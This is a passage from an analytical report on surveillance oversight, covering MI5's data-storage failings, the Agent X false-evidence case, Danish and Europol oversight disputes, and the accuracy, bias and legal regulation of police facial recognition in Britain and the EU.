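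Correspondence that became public in 2024 showed that the supplier, Microsoft, had told Scottish policing bodies it could not guarantee that their data would stay in the UK. Plastow had no power to ask the company himself.

### MI5's data storage

MI5 may keep intercepted material only if it limits copying and access, and deletes the material when it no longer needs it. For years MI5 could not be sure that it was meeting these conditions on one of its main computer systems. The judicial commissioners who approved its warrants did not know this and had relied on MI5's descriptions of its safeguards.

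MI5 eventually reported the problem itself. *MI5 ungoverned spaces challenge*, a page by the campaign group Privacy International, lists the documents that followed. MI5's director wrote to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on 11 March 2019, inspectors reported on 29 March, and the commissioner issued a decision on 5 April. A second inspection report came three weeks later.

The commissioner at the time, Adrian Fulford, had powers over both inspections and warrants. His inspectors established what had happened, and he could then make new warrants conditional on MI5 fixing the problems. Without new warrants, MI5 could not lawfully continue most of its interception. Fulford found that MI5 had handled material unlawfully and that what it had told the judicial commissioners was inconsistent with what it knew. He compared MI5's position to "special measures", the British term for close supervision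 of a failing school or hospital.

The public learned most of the details through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty, which later brought a further claim with Privacy International. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled that MI5's failings dated from late 2014 and that its management board should have dealt with them urgently. It also found that successive Home Secretaries had signed warrants without making adequate enquiries. MI5 had pointed to the complexity of its systems and the pressure of counter-terrorism work, in a period that included the attacks of 2017. Those pressures may explain why repairs took so long, but not why nobody told the commissioner. The tribunal declared the conduct unlawful but did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the material.

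Inspectors had visited MI5 throughout those years, but they had looked mainly at whether the warrants were justified. Those checks would not reveal that the computer storing the results couldn't delete them.

### Agent X and the finding that IPCO removed

Agent X was a neo-Nazi who informed on extremist networks for MI5. A BBC investigation found that he had abused two former partners and had used his MI5 role to terrorise one of them, known publicly as Beth. In June 2020, MI5's head of communications told the BBC reporter Daniel De Simone that X was an agent, to try to persuade him to leave X out of a story. There were nine calls, some lasting 40 minutes or more.

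MI5's public policy is to neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an agent. There is a good reason for this. If MI5 denied the claim in one case and stayed silent in another, people would take the silence as confirmation, and that person might be killed. But in January 2022, when the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from identifying X, a senior MI5 officer gave false evidence that MI5 had kept to this policy with De Simone.

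IPCO (2025) has published a chronology of its part in the case. It had not looked at Agent X before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to it about the BBC's interest. Inspectors first reviewed the case in May and inspected it in detail in August. They found poor records and serious failings in how MI5 had managed the agent, including in its duties to protect the people around him. They also found a document authorising the head of communications to tell De Simone that X was an agent, and concluded that he had done so.

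In February 2023, IPCO sent MI5 a draft report to fact-check. MI5 denied telling the BBC anything. IPCO asked for documents to support the denial in April, and Leveson asked again in writing in December. He told MI5 that his inspectors were entitled to infer from the records that it had disclosed X's role. MI5 again gave firm assurances. It had no records from the time of the calls, so it sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the High Court.

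IPCO then removed the finding. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* compares the draft with the final version of March 2024, in which IPCO stated that MI5 had agreed a plan not to disclose X's role. The agreed plan was in fact to disclose it. IPCO also stated that MI5 had no policy of recording all such conversations with journalists, when it did have one. Finally, IPCO stated that De Simone's own court statement confirmed that no disclosure had taken place. The court statement did not confirm this, and IPCO accepts that this last error came from its own reading of the statement.

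The evidence that persuaded IPCO repeated the same false account in another form. MI5 had given that account to the court, and IPCO treated its use in court as a reason to believe it. Neither the court nor IPCO had obtained independent confirmation.

MI5 had also argued that a disclosure would have left a record, so the lack of one showed that there had been no disclosure. But MI5's media policy required staff to write up every contact with a journalist, and nobody had written up any of the nine calls, so the missing record could not show what anyone had said in them. In *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, the High Court pointed out in July 2025 that missing notes should have made MI5 less confident about what had happened (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025).

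The judges thought that neither the inspectors nor the *special advocates*, the security-cleared lawyers who represent an excluded party in secret hearings, could take the matter further in the face of clear denials. IPCO adds that whether MI5 had disclosed X's role was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have kept a clear record either way. IPCO criticised the poor records even more firmly in the final report.

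This defence is only partly convincing. Asking De Simone would have been risky because the question might have confirmed that X was an agent. But IPCO could have recorded the point as disputed, since it had a document to set against MI5's unsupported assertion. The point also mattered a great deal to Beth, who was suing MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In June 2024, three months after IPCO's final report, the tribunal let MI5 keep X's status officially secret and praised how far MI5 had gone to uphold its policy.

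### How the truth about Agent X came out

The false account came to light because De Simone had kept notes and a recording, not through any official safeguard. When he told MI5 in November 2024 that he planned to report the truth, government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its whole statement and invited him to produce evidence. MI5's lawyers listened to the recording at the BBC on 13 December. Five days later the government warned the judge that MI5's evidence might be wrong.

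MI5 began an internal investigation, and the government appointed an outside lawyer, Jonathan Jones, to carry out a separate review. Both concluded that nobody had deliberately misled the court. They blamed an officer's imperfect memory and the lack of notes. But neither had asked De Simone, the only other person on most of the calls, for his account or his remaining records. The public version of Jones's review also left out that IPCO had once reached the correct conclusion. The judge found out about IPCO's inspection only after he pressed MI5 to hand over the secret version.

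Carr and colleagues held that they could not rely on either investigation and recommended that IPCO carry out a new one. IPCO (2025) announced later that month that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal had also asked for answers about MI5's duty of candour. In September the Prime Minister directed Leveson to investigate at the government's expense, according to IPCO (2025). Leveson gave the task to his deputy, John Goldring. Choosing Leveson's office was slightly awkward because it had accepted the false assurances, but few other bodies had the clearance and access to do the work.

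IPCO sent its *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* to the Attorney General in December 2025. In it, Leveson said he was satisfied with MI5's cooperation but found it surprising that relevant material was still turning up more than three years after his inspectors first examined the case.

Goldring's July 2026 report rejected the explanation of an honest lapse of memory. According to IPCO, he found that the officer who had spoken to De Simone knew throughout what he had done. Others in MI5 also knew, but the false account persisted. *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, reports that he found one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies" and another had misrepresented what he had been told. Goldring also found that nobody had obtained proper authorisation for the disclosure, so the document inspectors found in 2022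 was not a proper authorisation. He thought MI5 should certainly have made further checks before assuring IPCO a second time.

The report also shows how the duty of candour can fail inside a large organisation. MI5 had used a *corporate witness statement*, in which one officer signs evidence gathered from several colleagues. The officer who signed it said he believed it, but the person with direct knowledge signed nothing. The lawyers assumed that everyone already understood the duty of candour, so they did not explain it to the people who supplied the information. Carr and colleagues advised that, in future cases, evidence should come from the person who knows the facts best, or else the statement should identify its sources and explain how their information was checked.

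After the 2022 inspection, MI5 revised its rules on handling agents, and IPCO has tested the new rules in later inspections. MI5 also apologised to Beth and paid her compensation. Lawless (2026) reported in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5. MI5 has begun a reform programme, which IPCO will monitor.

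Nobody has faced a court penalty over MI5's misleading evidence. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its director general or any individual officer would not be in the public interest (The Straits Times, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The court left open the possibility that police might pass evidence of an offence to prosecutors.

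The legal commentator Green, in *Spies and judges*, finds several of the court's reasons unconvincing. The judges said that a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, but courts fine water companies and charities that could also put the money to good use. He is more persuaded by their point that a court can't simply adopt another investigator's findings, especially when the people concerned dispute them. He doubts a prosecution will follow, because prosecutors must also consider the public interest.

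The court considered only the false evidence given to judges. The Investigatory Powers Act sets no specific penalty for giving a false assurance to IPCO, so an officer who misleads an inspector has even less to fear than one who misleads a court.

### Danish military intelligence

In November 2019, one or more whistleblowers inside Denmark's military intelligence service gave a large amount of material about the service to the Danish Intelligence Oversight Board, which checks the country's intelligence services. The board used the material to start an investigation and announced its main conclusions in August 2020. It said the service had withheld key information and given the board incorrect information over several years. It also said the service had unlawfully collected and passed on data about Danish citizens.

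The defence minister immediately suspended the head of the service and several colleagues, and parliament set up a commission of inquiry led by a judge. The service could say little to defend itself because the operations were secret.

In December 2021 the commission found no basis for criticising the service or its leaders over the board's main allegations. It rejected the claim that the service had misled the board, and it found no general unlawful collection or sharing of data about Danes. Most of the commission's report is secret, as is most of the board's.

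Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the board misread the whistleblowers' documents or the commission applied a more forgiving standard. The commission heard from the people accused, so its conclusion deserves considerable weight. The case is sometimes cited as a triumph of whistleblowing, but it also shows the risk of an office acting publicly on leaked documents that someone else selected. Officials lost their posts for more than a year over accusations that a judge-led inquiry then rejected.

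### Findings that led to a new rule

In the British communications data case, inspectors found the problem themselves, and the agencies hid nothing. At a 2023 inspection, they learned that MI5 had arrangements for companies to give it data voluntarily. Some of those companies counted as telecommunications operators for at least part of their business. Under the official code of practice, public authorities were not to invite operators to disclose communications data by relying on exemptions in data protection law.

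MI5 and GCHQ argued that the companies didn't need an exemption. Data protection law requires companies to be open with people about what happens to their data, and the agencies said existing statutes met this requirement by allowing companies to share data with them. Leveson disagreed. He thought it wholly unrealistic to expect customers to know complex legislation, or to foresee that a company would hand over their confidential data when no law required it. According to IPCO, he concluded that both agencies had made a reportable error. The error was not a crime, because an operator's free consent is lawful authority for obtaining the data.

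But Leveson also accepted the agencies' practical point that the legal definition of a telecommunications operator is so broad that they may not know whether a company falls within it, or whether the data they want counts as communications data. The government removed the provision from the new code, which took effect in June 2025. Leveson's full reasons did not appear until his annual report that December, too late for Parliament to use them in any debate on the new code.

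Dropping an unworkable rule can be the right response to a breach. But this rule protected people who didn't know companies were sharing their data, and a narrower version might have kept some of that protection.

In a similar dispute at Europol, the EU's police agency, the overseer had the power to give orders. National police forces send Europol huge datasets from their investigations, including information about many people with no link to crime. Europol's director raised the problem with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, in 2019. The supervisor investigated, issued a formal reprimand in 2020 and ordered deletions in January 2022. Under the order, Europol had six months to sort each new dataset and then had to delete data on anyone it had not linked to crime. It had a year to comply for the data it already held.

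Europol replied that complex investigations into terrorism or child abuse often take longer than six months, and that it can't know who matters in a dataset before analysing it. EU lawmakers were already revising the law that governs the agency. The new version took effect in June 2022, less than six months after the order. It gave Europol more time to sort data and let it keep using much of the older material that the supervisor had told it to delete.

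The supervisor asked the EU's General Court to annul these provisions, arguing that an overseer can't be independent if lawmakers can retroactively cancel its orders. At first instance, in 2023, the court held that he had no right to bring the claim, so it did not rule on the argument. Elected lawmakers decide what the police may do, so not every change in the law after a finding is an attack on oversight. They can legitimately change the rule for future data. Making past breaches lawful is harder to defend, because it gives an agency reason to ignore a limit and wait for lawmakers to loosen it.

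The same law removed much of the effect of the supervisor's most important order, but it also strengthened some of his powers over Europol for future disputes and created a fundamental rights officer inside the agency.

### Whistleblowing to an oversight office

Anyone can use IPCO's published procedure for whistleblowers, not only staff of the bodies it oversees. IPCO received three new disclosures in 2024. Leveson found the allegations in one, about a government department, unsubstantiated. IPCO closed another because it had too little information to investigate, and was still investigating the third, about the prison service in England and Wales, when it wrote its report.

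Three is a small number for more than 600 public authorities. It may mean that staff have few serious concerns or that they raise them internally. But Goldring found that several people in MI5 knew the truth about the calls to De Simone, and none of the published accounts mentions any of them going to IPCO, although they could legally have done so throughout. An officer who did would have had to contradict senior colleagues, and so few people knew the truth that the source would have been easy to guess.

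A whistleblower who goes to an inspector instead of a newspaper doesn't need to copy secret documents or smuggle them out, because the inspector already has the right to see the agency's files. Telling the inspector which file to open or whom to question can be enough. Access to the files also reduces the danger of the Danish case, because the inspector can read the surrounding documents instead of relying on the ones the whistleblower chose.

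### When access to files is enough

The Agent X case suggests that access to files can be useful even if an agency lies. The inspectors had access, found the right document and drew the right conclusion from it. They then mistakenly gave up that conclusion because of an assurance that MI5 could not support.

In the case of MI5's data storage, the paperwork described safeguards that the computer system could not reliably apply, so reading more paperwork would not have helped. Someone had to test the system, for example by choosing material that MI5 should have deleted and checking whether any copies remained.

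An agency has less room to offer reassurance when an overseer asks it to account for specific items, because it must produce them or admit that it can't, even if it sincerely believes that its controls are good. In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to audit the portable devices that they used for sensitive data. Both agencies could not locate a considerable number of the devices, though most of the missing ones had encryption or a PIN.

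All of these failures became known because something went wrong for the agency. In the Foreign Office case, an application cited a document that officials did not want to share, and De Simone happened to have recorded a call. The lawyers who represented Beth say in the Centre for Women's Justice's *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5 to manage the risks* that the public could examine MI5's handling of X only because he had told Beth about his role and MI5 later had to confirm it. They worry that other agents may pose similar risks to women.

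IPCO's March 2024 report had contained a false finding for nine months when MI5's lawyers heard the recording. Until then, it looked like any other inspection report in which an agency had corrected a factual mistake.

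## Facial recognition: field observation and court rulings

IPCO can require an agency to hand over files it would rather withhold. The Surveillance Camera Commissioner had no such power when police in London and South Wales began scanning faces in the street. The commissioner could advise a force, observe the cameras in use if the force agreed, and write to ministers. Much of what the public learned about the technology in those years came instead from two academics to whom the police had given access and from a lawsuit brought by a man in Cardiff.

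### How live facial recognition works

A police deployment has four steps:

1. Officers draw up a *watchlist* of people they want to find, and software converts each person's photograph into a set of numbers that describes the face.
2. Cameras on a van or lamp post film passers-by, and the software converts their faces into numbers too.
3. The software scores how similar each passer-by is to each person on the watchlist. If a score reaches a *threshold* that the police have chosen, the system produces an alert.
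4. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The cameras in London generally move from place to place, according to *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology in London*, a barristers' guide from 25 Bedford Row. If a face produces no match, the system deletes its biometric data immediately.

Lowering the software's threshold for a match catches more wanted people but also wrongly flags more passers-by. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the software that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police were using. At a threshold of 0.6, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 people on it, and one in 60,000 when it had 1,000.

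Suppose 60,000 people walk past a camera, and ten of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. At those rates, the system flags about nine of the ten and about ten strangers, so roughly half the alerts are wrong. Cutting the list to 1,000 names reduces the false alerts to one. But if police cut names at random, only one listed person is likely to walk past, and the share of wrong alerts barely changes. That share falls only if police keep the names of the people most likely to be nearby.

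An overseer therefore needs to see the threshold, the number of faces scanned, every alert (including those officers rejected) and what happened to each person officers stopped. The overseer also needs the watchlist, with the reason for each entry and the date someone last checked it. The system keeps no record of the wanted people it misses, so the only way to count misses is to put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the camera.

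In *Home Office Consultation*, his February 2026 reply to the government's plans for a new law, Webster asked for a regulator that would audit match thresholds and check for both false matches and missed matches. He wanted it to visit forces to check who had authorised each watchlist and whether images were removed on time. He also wanted the technology tested in real weather and lighting. He warned that good tests are slow and expensive, so forces may settle for the supplier's own.

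### The London trials

The Met ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Peter Fussey, a criminologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both then at the University of Essex, observed the last six, from June 2018 to February 2019. They sat with the operators, went out with officers on the street, attended briefings and read the planning documents. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) followed the alerts to their outcomes:

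| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers accepted it but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |
| **Total** | **42** |

Only 8 of the 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct. The Met preferred to divide the false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in a thousand. Both calculations are legitimate, but the Met's measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, and the researchers' measures how far an officer can trust an alert.

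Officers in these trials looked at both pictures and believed the match before stopping 22 people, but they were wrong about 14 of them. Police forces often defend the technology by pointing out that a human officer makes the final decision, and this review did help, raising the share of correct matches from 19% to 36%. But Fussey and Murray also saw officers stop people because of an alert and check the match afterwards. Some of the watchlist data was out of date, so the list included people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful.

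The Met complained that the report was negative and unbalanced. The sample was small, and the police have since changed their software and settings, so the percentages don't describe current performance. An inspector could repeat the exercise with any force today, whereas Fussey and Murray needed the Met's permission and had no right to return to check for changes.

### Later tests of accuracy and bias

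Performance has improved greatly since then. The Met's annual report on live facial recognition for the year to September 2025 recorded more than three million faces scanned and about 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. The laboratory's rate for a threshold of 0.6 and a list of 10,000 would imply about 500 false alerts. The Met uses a stricter threshold, which probably explains much of the difference. The counts are the Met's own, and nobody outside the force routinely checks them against the logs.

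Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met considered the number too small to show bias. But even if 40% of the passers-by had been Black, the chance of eight or more of ten random errors falling on Black people would be about 1%. The cause may be the watchlist rather than the software. False alerts occur when passers-by resemble someone on the list, so a list with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software works equally well on all faces. An inspector would need the ethnic make-up of both the crowd and the list to tell which explanation is right.

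The threshold also affects bias. In the laboratory's 2023 tests, the software showed no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at 0.6 or above, but at lower settings it wrongly flagged Black people more often. A force could therefore cite the favorable result while running the software at a lower setting, where it doesn't hold.

Police use *retrospective* facial recognition to compare a picture from, say, a shop camera with stored custody photographs. The laboratory also tested the software that forces use to search the national police database. At one of the lower settings, it produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%.

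The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police leaders had learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the order a month later. Some of the lost leads would have pointed to real offenders, but the people who wanted the leads made the decision among themselves. The Information Commissioner's office said that nobody had told it about the bias, and the biometrics and camera commissioner's post was vacant at the time.

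According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a page on a site that republishes parliamentary business, a replacement algorithm had shown no statistically significant bias and would begin operational testing in early 2026. Meanwhile, the government asked the police inspectorate to check that forces were applying safeguards against the old algorithm's errors. In November 2026 the Home Office announced that forces could start rolling out the new algorithm in 2027, more than two years after police leaders learned of the problem.

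### The Bridges ruling

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, once on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and again at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. His legal challenge failed in the High Court in 2019, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*.

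The main problem was that neither the law nor the force's policies adequately limited officers' discretion over whom to put on a watchlist or where to set up the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anybody. The force's interference with Bridges's privacy therefore did not meet the European Convention on Human Rights requirement to be "in accordance with the law". This also undermined the force's data protection assessment, which had wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe the right to privacy.

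The force had also failed in its equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased. The supplier would not reveal what data it had trained the software on, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but they held that a police force cannot pass its duty to a company, and that having a person check each alert did not fulfil that duty.

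Bridges lost on proportionality. The court accepted that the effect on him was negligible and refused to multiply it by the number of other people scanned. This is the hardest part of the ruling to accept, because an overseer who can consider only one passer-by at a time will never find that mass scanning has gone too far. Scanning another million people doesn't change the effect on any one of them. The judges had reason to be careful, since a court decides a claimant's case and has no good way to add up slight intrusions on other people. An inspector or a legislature is better suited to do that.

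### What the camera commissioner contributed

Tony Porter, then the Surveillance Camera Commissioner, intervened in the case, which allowed him to make submissions without being a party. He had already published guidance for police on facial recognition and had long pressed the Home Office to update the 2013 camera code. The judges treated the code as part of the legal framework, and its lack of guidance on watchlists and locations helped Bridges win.

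Porter's advice had its greatest effect after a member of the public went to court. By then, South Wales Police had used the system about fifty times and may have scanned half a million faces. Porter had no power to make the force test for bias or to make the supplier open its records, although the failure to test turned out to be unlawful.

After the ruling, the commissioner issued new guidance. Under a revised code that took effect in January 2022, forces were to publish their criteria for watchlists and locations. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, issued national guidance the same year. These were improvements, but forces still wrote their own policies, and the commissioner gained no power to check whether officers followed them.

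### London's policy in the High Court

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence, walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted that September.

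Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their case on 21 April 2026. According to the press summary of the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the facial recognition policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior authorisation. Before every deployment, someone must assess whether it is proportionate, including its effect on lawful protest. The judges held that these rules fixed the faults found in *Bridges*.

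The claimants argued that officers could call almost any busy part of London a crime hotspot, because the policy lets them draw on "operational experience". The court interpreted this as the force's collective experience, used alongside crime data, rather than one officer's hunch. It also found no necessary link between hotspots and crowds, since many busy places don't qualify and some quiet ones do.

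The court ruled on the Met's written policy. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* quotes the judges' remark that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted". In the legal commentary *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) argues that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. No one has yet asked a court whether scanning millions of people a year is proportionate, or whether the Met's officers follow the policy.

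The judges set aside much of the evidence about practice. Carlo had watched many deployments, but the judges found that she had acted as an advocate, and they excluded or gave no weight to large parts of her statements. They also refused expert reports on how much of London the policy could cover and how well the technology worked, because neither question would settle whether the policy was lawful. The judges were probably right about the limits of judicial review, but this leaves no obvious forum for field observation. A commissioner with a right to inspect could collect the same kind of evidence without being a campaigner and act on it without a lawsuit.

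The claimants intended to appeal, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

### The police case and the reply

The main argument for facial recognition is that it leads to arrests. The Law Gazette reported that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, credited it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, for offences including rape, domestic abuse and robbery. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tried cameras on lamp posts and similar fixtures in Croydon, south London. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Met planned to install the same kind of camera in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

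The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area from the year before. On its own, this is weak evidence, because crime may have fallen in districts without cameras too. The arrests are better evidence, although some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway.

At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. The other 79 had done nothing wrong that day, as far as the figures show, and for them the cameras served as a compliance check. Checking compliance is a different purpose from finding fugitives, even if many people would support it, and an overseer should ask whether the force's published criteria cover it.

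Ministers also argue that the police already have plenty of rules to follow. Besides general human rights, equality and data protection law, forces must follow the camera code, the College of Policing's guidance and their own published policies, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament. An independent laboratory has tested the algorithm used in the government-funded vans.

Civil liberties groups reply that Parliament wrote none of these rules for facial recognition. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies without any specific legislation. The group wants the Met to stop using it until Parliament has passed a law. Liberty welcomed the government's promise of one in May 2026 but said the safeguards should have come before the cameras. Computer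 Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June several digital rights groups sent the Home Secretary a joint letter on the minimum protections the law should contain.

Their argument is strongest on independent scrutiny. In November 2025 a member of Parliament asked what independent scrutiny the government's ten new facial recognition vans would receive and when the public would see the conclusions. The minister cited the National Audit Office, which examines Home Office spending, and then several independent bodies that oversee live facial recognition (Parallel Parliament, *Police*, 2025). The Information Commissioner can enforce data protection law, and the inspectorate can examine a force's performance. But the camera commissioner, whose code deals most directly with these vans, cannot demand the vans' logs.

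Members of Parliament have also asked the commissioner for advice. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the committee's chair wrote to the Home Secretary about bias and the use of the technology on children, then met Webster to discuss it. An officer without powers can have influence this way, but Webster can tell the committee only what police forces have chosen to show him.

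### The government's plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government proposed to give a new oversight body some of the powers the commissioner lacks. Its consultation had drawn 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government had also surveyed a representative sample of 3,920 adults.

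The new body would combine the existing oversight roles, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office intends the law to cover other public bodies as well as the police. A statutory code of practice would set rules for all forces, with a separate code for shops and other businesses. Police could use facial recognition only if doing so was proportionate and "intelligence led", which the government explains as a belief that wanted people could be in the area. That test could be very loose, because an officer with thousands of names on a watchlist could honestly believe that one of those people might be in almost any London high street.

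The new body would need evidence from inside a police force to win an injunction against it, a step the plan reserves for extreme cases. The power to seek injunctions therefore depends on a right to obtain that evidence. The government's consultation listed "requesting information" as a possible function, but this would add little if a force could decline. The body would also need a way to get information from suppliers, since in *Bridges* a company held the missing information.

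Webster had asked for more steps between advice and a court case. Under his scheme, forces could audit themselves, but the regulator would check samples and penalise anyone who did not cooperate. It could issue compliance notices, give an instruction to stop if the danger was serious, and seek an injunction as a last resort. Low-risk uses would only need to follow the code. Before a high-risk use began, the regulator would have to see evidence that it complied.

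He also wanted the regulator to be responsible for the code, but the government plans to write it "in consultation with" the new body. The Home Office pays for the vans, commissions the tests and publicizes the arrests, so it has an interest in a permissive code. An elected minister should arguably decide how much surveillance the public must accept, but technical rules, such as how to report false alerts, don't need a minister's decision.

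In his statement of 17 November, published by the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Webster reported seeing "differences in practice between police forces" at recent deployments. He did not name the forces or describe the differences. Some variation was predictable, because after *Bridges* each force wrote its own policy. The differences would matter if, for example, one force used a lower match threshold than its neighbour, because the same person would then be more likely to be wrongly stopped in that force's area.

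Webster's statement also listed seven open questions. He asked which oversight arrangements would be in the act and which only in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether a particular technology worked and was acceptable. He also asked what "meaningful oversight" would mean in practice, how national standards would emerge, how anyone would enforce the rules against businesses, and whether the new body would have enough money. The choice between act and code is especially important for access because a minister can revise a code much more easily than an act, and a code cannot readily give an inspector a power that Parliament has not granted.

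The Police Reform Bill had not been laid before Parliament when Webster wrote, so it could not yet address his points. The bill is also meant to include a contested reorganisation of policing. Shaw, a journalist, wrote the day before in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (2026) that ministers still had to decide whether to go through with fundamental change. A dispute over the structure of police forces could therefore delay the rules on cameras. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including the governance needed to keep its use proportionate. Its *New inquiry* (2026) sets a deadline of 3 February for written evidence.

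By 20 November, 100 Met officers were trying out handheld facial recognition, which lets an officer scan the face of someone in front of them. Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that officers could do this without the person's consent. Webster expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies to the law.

### Approval before deployment in the European Union

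Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in certain serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in member states that have passed their own laws allowing them.

Each use also needs approval from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding. In urgent cases police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data and results. Liberty wants Britain to adopt this procedure.

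The British police could object that a hotspot deployment looks for hundreds of people at once and would rarely fit the European exceptions. That is true, and it is a large part of the difference between the two systems. An objection about workload would be weaker, because the Met carried out about 200 deployments in the year to September 2025, a small fraction of the warrant applications that the judicial commissioners handle each year.

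Prior approval still covers only a plan, as in the Dutch hacking cases, so someone must check what police actually did. The EU law partly addresses this by requiring police to notify the data protection authority and another regulator of each use, but those authorities have to check the logs themselves. Under the British plan, a court could stop a force only after the new body had found a serious breach and gathered enough evidence to prove it.

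## What happened when posts fell vacant or members were dismissed

England and Wales had no biometrics commissioner from August 2024 to July 2025. In January 2025, the American privacy board lost most of its members within days. The police and intelligence agencies kept working during these gaps, so the gaps show roughly what the overseers had been doing.

### The plan to abolish the commissioner

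In 2023 the British government put forward the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. It would have scrapped the surveillance camera code and abolished the posts of biometrics commissioner and surveillance camera commissioner, which one person had held since 2021. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner would have taken over individual decisions about DNA and fingerprints, but the bill did not assign the rest of the work to anyone.

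Ministers argued that oversight was fragmented and that the commissioner duplicated the work of other bodies, such as the ICO and the police inspectorate. They believed this overlap caused difficulties for police forces and councils. They also wanted a law based on general principles, because rules about particular technologies go out of date.

Fraser Sampson, the commissioner at the time, asked professors Fussey and Webster to work out what the bill would remove. *Changes to the functions of the BSCC* (Fussey and Webster, 2023) drew on interviews with police leads, camera operators, regulators and academics. Fussey had observed the London facial recognition trials, and Webster now holds both commissioner posts. Each had led part of the commissioner's national camera strategy, so they knew the office well but did not assess it as outsiders.

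Much of the work they expected to disappear was not in the statute. The camera commissioner had few legal duties, but the office had built on them to develop a certification scheme, technical standards, a buyer's guide, training and an advice service that helped operators avoid costly mistakes. It had also worked on the governance of number-plate cameras and the security of Chinese-made cameras at sensitive sites. Repealing the code would have ended all of this, and the bill also dropped the annual report to Parliament.

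Fussey and Webster rejected the claim of duplication. The ICO's guidance covers the data that cameras produce, while the camera code covers the whole system. A camera can discourage people from joining a protest even if the police handle every image correctly. The ICO had also asked for more resources, which suggests it was not already doing the commissioner's job. Several other bodies that ministers named had little or no record of dealing with cameras.

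The two professors accepted that the system needed simplifying and that laws tied to one technology become outdated. But the bill kept detailed rules for DNA and fingerprints and had none for faces. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (2023) had already told the committee examining the bill that this gap was a problem for the police as well as the public. In Scotland, Brian Plastow said the plan would further weaken oversight of what was already a "Biometric Wild West", Computer Weekly reported.

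The government's case was stronger for the DNA and fingerprint decisions. Unlike the biometrics commissioner, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner has a team of judges who already read secret files, so the work would not stop when one person left.

### Eleven months without a commissioner

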